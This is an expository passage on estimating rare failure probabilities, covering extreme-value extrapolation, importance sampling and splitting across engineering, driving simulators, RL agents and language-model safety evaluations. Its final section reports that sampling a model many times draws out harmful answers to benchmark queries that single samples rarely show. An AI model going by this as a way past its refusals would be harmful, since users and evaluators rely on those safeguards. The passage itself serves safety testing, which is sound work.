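After fitting the shape and scale, the analyst checks the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which compares each observed excess with the value the model predicts for its rank. At a threshold of 13.6 millimetres, the Padova points lie close to the expected line, but the uncertainty bands around the highest values are very wide. The plot also checks the fit only within the range of the data, and the analyst needs estimates beyond that range.

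If λ values a year exceed the threshold on average, the level that one value in T years exceeds is

u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1)

The 13.6-millimetre threshold gives 663 exceedances in 139 summers, or 4.8 a year. The fitted shape is 0.08 and the 100-year level is 109.5 millimetres, which implies a scale of about 12 millimetres. Another procedure in the review gave a threshold of 37.9 millimetres, with 100 exceedances, a shape of 0.24 and a 100-year level of 124.6 millimetres. The table uses the formula to extrapolate both fits.

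| Level | Threshold 13.6 mm, shape 0.08 | Threshold 37.9 mm, shape 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 110 mm | 125 mm |
| 1,000 years | 160 mm | 220 mm |
| 10,000 years | 220 mm | 400 mm |

The two fits differ by 14% at 100 years, which is within the length of the record, and by a factor of nearly two at 10,000 years.

Other procedures, most of them built on Hill's estimator, assume a positive shape parameter and a pure power law above the threshold. On the same data, they gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest figure cannot be right, since about 40 days in the 139 summers had more than 48 millimetres of rain.

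The last step is to attach an interval to the estimate, and the profile likelihood gives a good one. For each candidate level, the analyst finds the best-fitting model that would produce it, then keeps the candidates whose fit is not significantly worse than the best overall. Data usually rule out low levels more firmly than high ones, so the interval extends further above the estimate than below it. For extreme rainfall on the coast of Venezuela, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) reports an estimate of 148 millimetres with a 95% interval from 109 to 247. A symmetric interval there could have badly understated the risk. Even a careful interval is often too narrow, because analysts commonly treat the threshold as known in advance.

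### When the average loss has no limit

A failure probability doesn't measure how far past the failure point a case goes. If losses grow with that distance, the average excess also matters. For a generalized Pareto tail with scale σ and shape ξ below 1, this average is σ/(1 − ξ).

When the shape parameter is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite. The average excess equals the area under the survival function, which for a shape of 1 is 1/(1 + x/σ). The area up to a distance C is σ × log(1 + C/σ), which grows without limit as C increases.

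The sample average becomes unreliable well before the shape reaches 1. The worst 1% of excesses make up 6% of the average excess when the shape is 0, but 70% when it is 0.9. A sample of 100 excesses has a 37% chance of containing none of that worst 1%, and if the shape is 0.9, its average will then be far too low.

Real losses have some upper limit, such as everything a company owns. This limit makes the expected loss finite, but the expected loss then depends on how high the limit is. Suppose losses have the survival function x^(−2/3) for x above 1, which corresponds to a shape of 1.5. The average loss is 28 if losses are capped at 1,000 and 298 if they are capped at a million. The cap must be at least as high as the largest observed loss, but how much higher it is can't be determined from the observed losses.

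Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 in 1,000. If v is the 1-in-1,000 level (which people in finance call the value-at-risk), then for a shape below 1,

conditional value-at-risk = v + (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ)

The second term is the average excess above v. The table uses the earlier example, in which 1% of cases exceed the threshold and the scale is 1, and shows both quantities as distances above the threshold.

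| Shape | 1-in-1,000 level | Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | 87 |
| 1 | 9.0 | infinite |

An analyst who reports only the 1-in-1,000 level would see little difference between shape parameters of 0.9 and 1. The buffered failure probability in the previous section applies the same idea in reverse, by fixing the average and finding the size of the group.

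### Five hundred simulated beams

In *Tail Modeling in Reliability-Based Design Optimization for Highly Safe Structural Systems*, University of Florida engineers Kim, Ramu and Queipo tested tail models on problems for which they could calculate the right answer. To avoid random sampling error, they used 500 evenly spaced points from known distributions instead of random draws. They fitted the models to the top 5% of these points and estimated the probability of exceeding the true 1-in-10,000 level, so the right answer was 10 in 100,000.

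For the exponential distribution, the estimate was within 1% of the truth. For the normal distribution, the estimate was only 3.9 in 100,000, and for a lognormal distribution it was 13 in 100,000. The paper's text describes the last two errors the wrong way round, but its table is clear. With a million points, the error in the estimated level for the normal distribution was almost unchanged, so it came from the formula, not a shortage of data.

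The error also grew with the distance extrapolated. The estimated level for the normal distribution was 1.3% too low at 1 in 1,000, 4.3% too low at 1 in 10,000 and 12.5% too low at 1 in a million. Because of that 12.5% error, a designer who built to the estimated 1-in-a-million level would get about 16 failures in a million instead of one.

With random samples, short extrapolations were accurate. In *System Reliability Analysis Using Tail Modeling* (2006), Ramu, Kim and colleagues simulated a beam fixed at one end, with randomly varying loads, strength and stiffness. A maximum-likelihood fit to 500 simulations estimated the safety factor with an average error of about 1%. But the target failure probability was 1 in 740, only slightly rarer than 500 simulations can show directly.

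In *Multiple tail median approach for high reliability estimation*, Ramu, Kim and Haftka (2010) extrapolated further, to a probability of 1.3 in 100,000. They again ran 500 simulations and fitted the 50 highest results to estimate the ratio of demand to capacity, which is 1 at failure. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times. The true ratio at that probability was 1.13, and the maximum-likelihood fit had a median error of 0.093, or about 8%. If an estimate is too low by that amount, the true chance of exceeding it is about 6 in 10,000, some forty times what the engineer believes.

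Ramu and colleagues compared this fit with four others. On the beam, the best method fitted a straight line to the tail, on a scale where a normal distribution plots as a straight line. Its median error was 0.030, and it suited the beam because all the beam's random inputs were normal. On a lognormal distribution with a very large spread, where the true ratio was about 11, neither the same method nor the maximum-likelihood fit gave a useful estimate, with median errors of 9.9 and 11 respectively.

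No method was best for every distribution, or even at every distance for one distribution. Ramu and colleagues therefore recommend using all five and taking the median, which was usually much closer to the best estimate than to the worst. On the beam, the median had a typical error of 0.044, and naive sampling needed about 500,000 simulations to match it. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was usually several times the actual error, so it served as a rough and mostly cautious error bar.

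### Objections to extrapolating

The theorems describe a limit, and real data can be far from it. The normal distribution has a shape of 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison give a formula for a local shape, which describes the tail better at any given level. For the normal distribution, the local shape is −0.27 at the 1-in-10 level, −0.13 at 1 in 100 and still −0.06 at 1 in 10,000. The Florida engineers likewise found a negative shape, −0.18, when they fitted the top tenth of normal data. A negative shape implies a maximum, which the normal distribution does not have, and this explains why their estimates for it were too low.

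Belzile and Davison reply that the fitted curve only needs to be accurate enough as far out as the application requires, even if its shape differs from the limit. Raising the threshold helps. When Kim and colleagues fitted the top 2% of the normal distribution instead of the top 10%, the error at the 1-in-a-million level fell from 19% to 7%. But in a random sample of 500, using the top 2% leaves only ten points to fit.

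Extremes also tend to cluster. A wet spell can push several days in a row over the threshold, and those days provide less information than the same number of separate storms, like the blocks of tests in the second section. If exceedances come in clusters of four on average, 100 of them provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error of a shape parameter near 0 doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Clustering also lowers the chance that at least one of n uses exceeds the 1-in-n level from 63% to about 22%, but when that happens, about four uses exceed it.

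When extremes are dependent and occur in clusters, statisticians can keep only the largest value in each cluster, or estimate the average cluster size and correct for it. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, ignoring the dependence led to large biases in the estimated levels.

Extrapolation is harder when failures have a mixture of causes. Suppose that the excesses in the earlier example are exponential with an average of 1, except that one exceedance in 100 has a more violent cause, whose excesses are also exponential but average 5. The chance that a case reaches 10 units beyond the threshold is then 1.4 in 100,000, about thirty times what it would be without the second cause. A sample of 100 exceedances has a 37% chance of containing no case of the second cause, and a model fitted to such a sample would not account for it.

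Analysts can fit each known cause separately. Belzile and Davison used only summer rain partly because rainfall in Padova varies with the season. If the causes are unknown, a high enough threshold would in principle leave mostly cases from the cause with the heavier tail. But in the example, the second cause accounts for half of the cases only beyond 5.7 units, which 1 case in 16,000 reaches, so collecting 100 exceedances there would take 1.6 million cases.

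The most basic objection is that observations carry no information about a region where nothing has been observed. Engelke and colleagues accept this and say that any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) calls it "an act of faith" to assume that the tail's regularity extends from the data to the unseen region. In December 1999, rainstorms set off floods and landslides that killed thousands in the Venezuelan state of Vargas. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* reports that a model fitted to the yearly maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures.

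Defenders of the method point out that without a tail model, the estimate of any level beyond the data is the largest value seen so far, which is often worse than an extrapolated estimate. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) compared the two approaches on simulated samples of 1,000. Estimates taken directly from the sample were strongly biased for levels that fewer than one draw in 1,000 exceeds, while extrapolated estimates were right on average. The simulated data had the regular tail that the method assumes, so the results show its advantage only when that assumption holds.

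Even then, the number of exceedances limits how far one can extrapolate. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) gives one such limit for heavy tails. If the target becomes rarer too quickly as the sample grows, the estimate may not converge on the true level. This is because the shape parameter, ξ, enters the estimated level as an exponent. If the target is 1,000 times as rare as passing the threshold, the level is roughly proportional to 1,000^ξ, so overestimating ξ by 0.1 doubles the estimated level. If the target is a million times as rare, the same error quadruples it.

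## How can failures too rare to observe be simulated?

Extrapolating from observed extremes works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, but engineers who have a computer model of the system can simulate the failures themselves. They steer the simulation toward rare conditions, where failures are common, and then correct the result for how rare those conditions are. In favorable cases, the two main methods, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can estimate a probability of 1 in a million from a few thousand runs. But both can miss a whole group of failures without any sign, and neither can correct an error in the simulator.

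### A hundred million runs

If the engineer runs the simulator n times with naive sampling, the expected number of failures is np, where p is the failure probability. When p is small, the standard deviation of that number is about √(np), so

relative error ≈ √(np)/(np) = 1/√(np)

Estimating a failure probability p with a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures, or about 100/p runs. If p is 1 in a million, that is 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one run a second. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

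### Drawing from the wrong distribution on purpose

Suppose fog occurs in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and engineers put fog in half of their simulations. Fog is then 500 times as common in the simulations as in real use, so they count each failure in fog as 1/500 of a failure. This method is called importance sampling, and the distribution the engineers draw from is called the proposal distribution.

In general, let f be the density of the input distribution, q the density of the proposal and F the set of inputs that cause failure. The failure probability is the integral of f over F. Multiplying and dividing by q doesn't change it:

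p = ∫ f(x) dx = ∫ (f(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx, with both integrals over F

The second integral is an average over draws from q, where each failing draw counts as f(x)/q(x) and every other draw counts as zero. To estimate p, the engineer adds the weights of the failing draws and divides by n. The estimate is right on average for any proposal that can produce every possible failure.

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in their natural proportions. Its density is f(x)/p on F and zero elsewhere, so every draw has weight p and a single draw gives p exactly. But to calculate that density, the engineer would already have to know p and which inputs fail.

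A good approximation can still greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 5, which has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. If the proposal is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on m, the weight of a draw x is e^(−mx + m²/2). The table shows how the choice of centre affects the error.

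| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws above 5 | Relative error with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive sampling) | 1 in 3.5 million | 5,900% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 84% | 9.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 68% |

Estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes about 570 draws with the proposal centred on 5, compared with 350 million for naive sampling. The number hardly rises as the failure becomes rarer. If failure requires the variable to exceed 6, which has a probability of 1 in a billion, a proposal centred on 6 needs about 690 draws.

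The last row of the table shows that producing more failures does not always improve the estimate. About 93% of the failure probability lies between 5 and 5.5, but a proposal centred on 8 puts only about five draws there in a sample of 1,000. The estimate depends almost entirely on those five draws.

### Searching for a good proposal

For a complicated simulator, nobody knows in advance where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, searches for a good one in rounds. The engineer picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different centres, and repeats these steps:

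1. Draw a sample from the current proposal and score each draw by how close it comes to failure.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that the most dangerous tenth of the draws reach, or at the failure point if that is less extreme.
3. Weight the draws beyond the threshold by f(x)/q(x), and choose the member of the family that fits them best.

"Best" here means closest to the ideal proposal for the temporary threshold, according to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the new centre is the weighted average of the draws beyond the threshold. A large sample would give these results in the example above.

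| Round | Current centre | Temporary threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

The final proposal is about as efficient as one centred on 5. The engineer then draws a new sample from it to estimate p.

### Thirteen times too low, with an error of 7.5%

Now suppose the system also fails when the variable falls below −4.5. That adds 3.4 failures in a million, so the true probability is 3.7 in a million. An engineer who knows only about the failures above 5 and centres the proposal there will almost certainly get an estimate of about 2.9 in 10 million, which is thirteen times too low. The calculated error will still be about 7.5%, because the sample will contain no failures below −4.5.

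The estimate is still right on average, but only because of draws that the engineer will never see in practice. A draw below −4.5 has a probability of about 1 in 10²¹ under this proposal, but its weight would be more than 10¹⁵, so these draws make up the difference when averaged over enough repetitions.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove a general version of this result. They also tested several methods on a problem with two inputs and two failure regions, including one setting with a failure probability of about 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was mostly below 5%. It performed well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but an engineer would have to know or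 guess that one was not enough.

One method computes an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. It assumes that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails, so any input less extreme than a safe one is safe. After a first batch of simulations, the engineer can rule out every input that is less extreme, in all respects, than one that passed. A neural network learns a smooth boundary that leaves all the remaining inputs on the dangerous side. Importance sampling then estimates their total probability by drawing samples around the most likely point of each dangerous region. In the test, the bound was never below the true value. The guarantee depends on the assumption, which may be reasonable for how fast another car approaches but fails for an image classifier that misreads one odd pattern of pixels and handles stronger versions of it correctly.

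When a system has few inputs, engineers can also guard against missing failures by sampling unusual conditions in every direction. Suppose the system in the example has a second normal input that doesn't affect failure. The pair of inputs lies more than 4.5 from the centre with probability e^(−4.5²/2), or 4 in 100,000. If the engineer draws 1,000 pairs from beyond that distance, about 92 will fail, including failures of both kinds, and the estimate's error is about 10%. Any failures closer to the centre need a separate sample. This method doesn't work with 100 inputs, because an ordinary draw already lies about 10 from the centre.

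### Six steps of one in ten

Multilevel splitting divides the path to failure into steps that are each fairly likely. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version called subset simulation in 2001 to estimate small probabilities of failure for structures with many random inputs.

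Suppose a score s rises as the system approaches failure and reaches zero when it fails. For any levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_(K−1))

The engineer estimates one factor at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. The first factor is 1 in 10.
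3. Discard the other 900 and copy the top 100 until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, many times over. Reject any change that takes the score back below the level, and accept the others according to how likely the new input is compared with the old one.
5. Score the new sample, set the next level, and continue until the level reaches zero. Multiply the factors together.

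The rule in step 4 is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Without it, the copies would drift towards inputs that hardly ever occur. After enough changes, the 1,000 inputs become a nearly fresh sample from the part of the input distribution above the level.

A failure probability of 1 in a million is the product of six conditional probabilities of 1 in 10. With n = 1,000 samples for each factor and p = 0.1, the naive sampling formula √((1 − p)/(np)) gives a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5%, per factor. If the errors are independent, the product has a relative error of about √6 times that, or 23%, from 6,000 samples. Naive sampling would need about 18 million runs to be as accurate.

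To bring the error down to 10%, each step needs 5,400 samples. The next table compares the two methods at that level of error.

| Failure probability | Naive sampling | Splitting, in steps of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 runs | 8,100 samples |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million runs | 32,400 samples |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion runs | 72,900 samples |

These are the best possible figures for splitting with steps of this size. They are calculated as if each new sample were independent of the last, but the copies start out identical, and each attempt to change one can take another run of the simulator.

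Splitting also needs a score that rises on the way to failure. If the simulator outputs only pass or fail, all 1,000 inputs in the first sample will almost certainly pass, so there is no top 100 to copy. A misleading score can be worse than no score. Suppose 1% of the top tenth of inputs are on the way to a second kind of failure, which scores poorly at first but eventually accounts for most failures. There is a 37% chance that the 100 copied inputs include none of these, which makes the estimate too low, much as in the example with two failure regions. In the test by Arief and colleagues, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% below the true value.

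### Neural networks and noisy inputs

Researchers applied these methods to several machine-learning systems in 2018. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) to estimate how often random changes to an input make a neural network give the wrong answer. For an image classifier, their score was the network's output for the leading wrong label minus its output for the right one. The score reaches zero when the network is about to change its answer.

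The first test used a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation of all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328. Naive sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

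When no failure exists, splitting never ends on its own, so Webb and colleagues stopped each run once its estimate fell below a chosen minimum and reported zero. An estimate of zero therefore means that the search found no failure, but it does not prove that none exists.

Splitting also took far more evaluations of the network than the ideal figures in the table. The experiments used 10,000 samples and tried 1,000 random changes to each one between levels, or up to 10 million evaluations per level. For a failure probability of 1 in a million, that adds up to about 50 million evaluations, about a quarter of what naive sampling would need for the same ideal error. At 1 in a billion, naive sampling would need about 1,500 times as many evaluations as splitting.

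On image classifiers, including one with about 2 million parameters, splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever failures were frequent enough to count. For rarer failures, the only check was whether the estimate stabilized as the number of random changes increased. Larger images needed more changes.

They also followed a network during training meant to make it robust to changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data. These failure probabilities are for uniform random noise around particular images, so they do not measure the error rate in ordinary use or the risk from someone who searches for an image that makes the network fail.

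### Learning from an agent's early failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied two systems for which the only result of a trial was whether the system had failed. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. After training on 300,000 trials, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000. Too few of its trials failed for the cross-entropy method to fit a proposal distribution, and splitting could not be used because no score measured how close a trial had come to failure.

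They therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse. They trained a neural network on these failures to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body's joints. Running this network takes far less computation than simulating a trial, so they could screen many starting conditions and simulate only those most likely to lead to failure.

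To find a single failure, they repeatedly drew a batch of starting conditions and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Estimating the failure probability required importance sampling. The outcome also depended on chance events after the start, so the ideal proposal is different from the one derived above. If g(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x, the best proposal is proportional to

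√g(x) × f(x)

A starting condition that leads to failure 1% of the time should appear a tenth as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one that always leads to failure. They replaced g with the network's prediction.

| Trials needed (typical agent) | Naive sampling | With the learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
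| Estimate the probability, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the probability, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the trials needed for an estimate to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Finding one humanoid failure took about 3,000 times fewer trials, but estimating the failure probability took only 34 times fewer, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

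Naive sampling took 77 hours on average to find a failure of the humanoid agent. Searching with the learned predictor was about 61 times faster, including the 70 minutes needed to train it. In a comparison of 50 versions of the agent, naive testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor helped select an agent more than three times as reliable as the one naive testing would have chosen.

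Uesato and colleagues compared their estimates with the true failure rates, which they measured with 5 million naive trials for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. This is their better evidence that the estimates covered all the important failures, but nobody could make that comparison for a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion. They also argue that if the estimates had missed important failures, the weights would have made them vary wildly. That argument is not enough on its own because the large weights may never appear in the sample, as the example with two failure regions shows.

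The method also assumes that a finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures during training. If training removes all the early kinds of failure and introduces a new one, the predictor may steer the tests away from it. A suggested safeguard is to run naive sampling alongside the method and use the naive estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it protects only against failures that are frequent enough for naive sampling to find.

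### Simulated traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to test self-driving software among five other cars on a simulated stretch of California highway about 2 kilometres long. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the other cars. Each run's score was its shortest time to collision, and the run counted as dangerous if this fell below a threshold.

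The simulation had about 500 random inputs, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 numbers in the network that drove the other cars. Importance sampling is difficult with so many inputs because each one contributes a factor to a draw's weight. Shifting 400 irrelevant normal inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation each multiplies the number of draws needed for the same error by more than 50, and shifting them by a fifth multiplies it by more than 8 million. The team therefore allowed only small shifts in the driver model.

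The search produced a proposal in which the other cars boxed in the car under test and those behind it drove 20% faster. For one version of the software, which did not use cameras, a naive run of 1.3 million simulations put the probability of the rarest event tested at 12 in a million. With 100,000 simulations each, importance sampling had a standard error of 9 in a million and naive sampling 14 in a million. But the search for the proposal had used another 500,000 simulations. Naive sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 5 in a million, making it more precise for this estimate than the search followed by importance sampling.

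On a camera-based version, the search took only 20,000 simulations, and the standard error for the rarest event was 1.8 in 100,000, compared with 4.6 for naive sampling. However, importance sampling gave the lower estimate at all four thresholds. At one of them it gave 19 in 100,000 where naive sampling gave 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. This is only weak evidence that the proposal missed some kinds of dangerous event, because the results for different thresholds come from the same simulations.

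The score also affected which dangers the search found. The team measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so a sideswipe produced a lower value than a crash into the front or back. Many of the runs rated most dangerous by this measure were sideswipes.

The events in this test were still far more common than fatal crashes. An event that occurs in 12 of a million 2-kilometre runs happens about once in 80,000 runs. At the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a death occurs about once in 74 million stretches of that length.

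A driving simulation contains many moments, most of them uneventful, and a test that changes the traffic at every moment has to multiply many weights. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously only at critical moments. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data so that the vehicles learned only from those that affect safety. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems.

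These speed-ups are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The number of simulations that naive sampling needs grows in proportion to 1/p, so the same method looks ten times better when the failure is ten times rarer. The speed-ups also depend on whether they include the computation used to find the proposal or train the vehicles.

More recent work has improved how splitting searches for failures. Webb's team had suggested replacing random changes with ones that follow the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Parulekar and Liu (2026) do this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* to keep the samples realistic while splitting moves them towards failure. They apply the method to the internal activations of small language models, and their estimates are only as reliable as the distribution they fit to those activations.

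### The simulator's own tail

All these methods estimate the failure probability of the simulated system under the simulated input distribution. More runs reduce the sampling error but cannot correct errors in either of these, which can be far larger than a sampling error of 7.5%. In the example of a normal variable that must exceed 5, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the true failure probability is 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times the calculated one. If the variable instead follows a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the true probability is about 1 in 8,700, some 400 times the calculated one.

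O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if their model of ordinary traffic is accurate. They trained the model on recordings that mostly show ordinary driving, but the probabilities depend on what drivers do just before a crash. They chose a training method they expected to work better in unfamiliar situations. Earlier research had found that the method reproduces human speeds, lane changes and hard braking realistically, but that mostly checks the middle of the distribution.

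Other parts of the tail came from modelling choices. The team represented differences between drivers by fitting a normal distribution to the parameters of several trained networks. They also chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds. Every car started at between 10 and 20 metres a second, so no simulation could begin with a car stopped in the lane. A failure that needed such a start would have an estimated probability of zero, however many simulations they ran.

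Importance sampling can increase the effect of simulator errors because it concentrates runs in conditions where engineers have the least data to check the results. If the simulated tyres behave unrealistically in a violent swerve, most of the crashes found may depend on this flaw. Engineers can remove false failures from the count by inspecting the failures and recreating some on a test track, but these checks can't reveal real failures that the simulator never produces.

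Importance sampling lets the engineer check how errors in the input distribution affect the estimate without running the simulator again. The weight of each draw is f(x)/q(x), so the engineer can replace f with another plausible distribution and recalculate the estimate from the same draws. In the example, the 1,000 draws centred on 5 give the answer for a standard deviation of 1.1 with an error of about 7%. This doesn't work for the Student's t distribution, because its tail is so much heavier than the proposal's that the variance of the weights is infinite. The engineer would need new draws from a proposal with a heavier tail.

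Simulated failures can be useful even when their estimated probabilities are unreliable. A crash with a simulated probability of 1 in a million may happen much more or less often on the road, but if engineers can reproduce it, they can fix its cause. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their search can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the traffic model is wrong.

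## How can the probability of a rare language-model output be estimated?

Evaluators can run the language model itself, so they avoid the errors of a simulator. But most safety evaluations take only one or a few answers to each query, far too few to reveal a rare harmful one. Since 2024, researchers have adapted importance sampling and splitting to language models and estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They have been able to check such low estimates only for simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, and only in small models. For harmful answers, mistakes by an automated judge can distort the estimate more than sampling error does.

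### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling test used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. The queries contain no tricks for getting around a model's training. The judge scored every answer between 0 and 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table compares single answers with 10,000 random ones for all five models.

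| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small samples can also give the wrong ranking of models. With few answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per query, it had given harmful answers to more.

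False alarms by the judge could explain part of these results, but the figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how much. The judge flagged an answer for 17.9% of that model's queries, so if false alarms were spread evenly across queries, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. This estimate assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, which may not be true.

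Sampling every query 10,000 times takes a lot of compute. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, asked which queries most need repeated sampling. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, another safety benchmark, and ran each one five times on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. In a separate test, they ran each prompt 150 times. Qwen's share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both tests (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt are enough to measure the average over thousands of prompts, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of showing no failures in five answers.

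They then trained a program to predict which of the prompts with five clean answers would fail in the longer test, based on the prompts' wording and the short-test results for other prompts. The tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed did nearly as well, finding 24% and 17%. Either ranking saves effort, but testing only the top tenth would still miss at least three-quarters of the hidden failures.

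### Inputs that trigger one word

Repeated sampling accounts for randomness in a model's answers, but failures can also be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare, as in the fixed-fault program of the first section. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied such failures in models that always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). They tried to estimate how often a randomly drawn input would make a model produce a particular token.

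The researchers tested three small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The models had one, two and four layers. The eight input distributions, in which each token was independent of the others, included strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, and random English or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many naive samples, even the most common target would appear 0.7 times on average, and the rarest 0.00007 times.

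Their first importance-sampling method changes the odds of each token separately at each position. It uses gradients to estimate how much a token raises the target's logit, the score by which the model ranks possible next tokens, and draws helpful tokens more often. Suppose a model produces the target only when three positions all contain helpful tokens, and each position independently has a 1 in 100 chance of containing one. The target's probability is then 1 in a million. If the method raises each chance to 1 in 2, one draw in eight produces the target, and each of these draws counts as (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The average over all draws is still 1 in a million.

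This method can go wrong when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the target appears whenever the last two tokens match, and 1,000 tokens are equally likely at each position, so the true probability is 1 in 1,000. A proposal that draws one particular token half the time at each position produces many matches, but nearly all are that token paired with itself. In 1,000 draws, there is a 78% chance that no other token produces a match, in which case the estimate is about 1 in a million, a thousand times too low.

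The second method therefore scores whole inputs. It uses a random walk that changes one token at a time under the Metropolis-Hastings rule described in the previous section and spends more time on inputs that give the target a high logit.

Both of these methods have to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton also tried two methods that run the model only on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the distribution's tail to estimate how often the target would have the highest logit.

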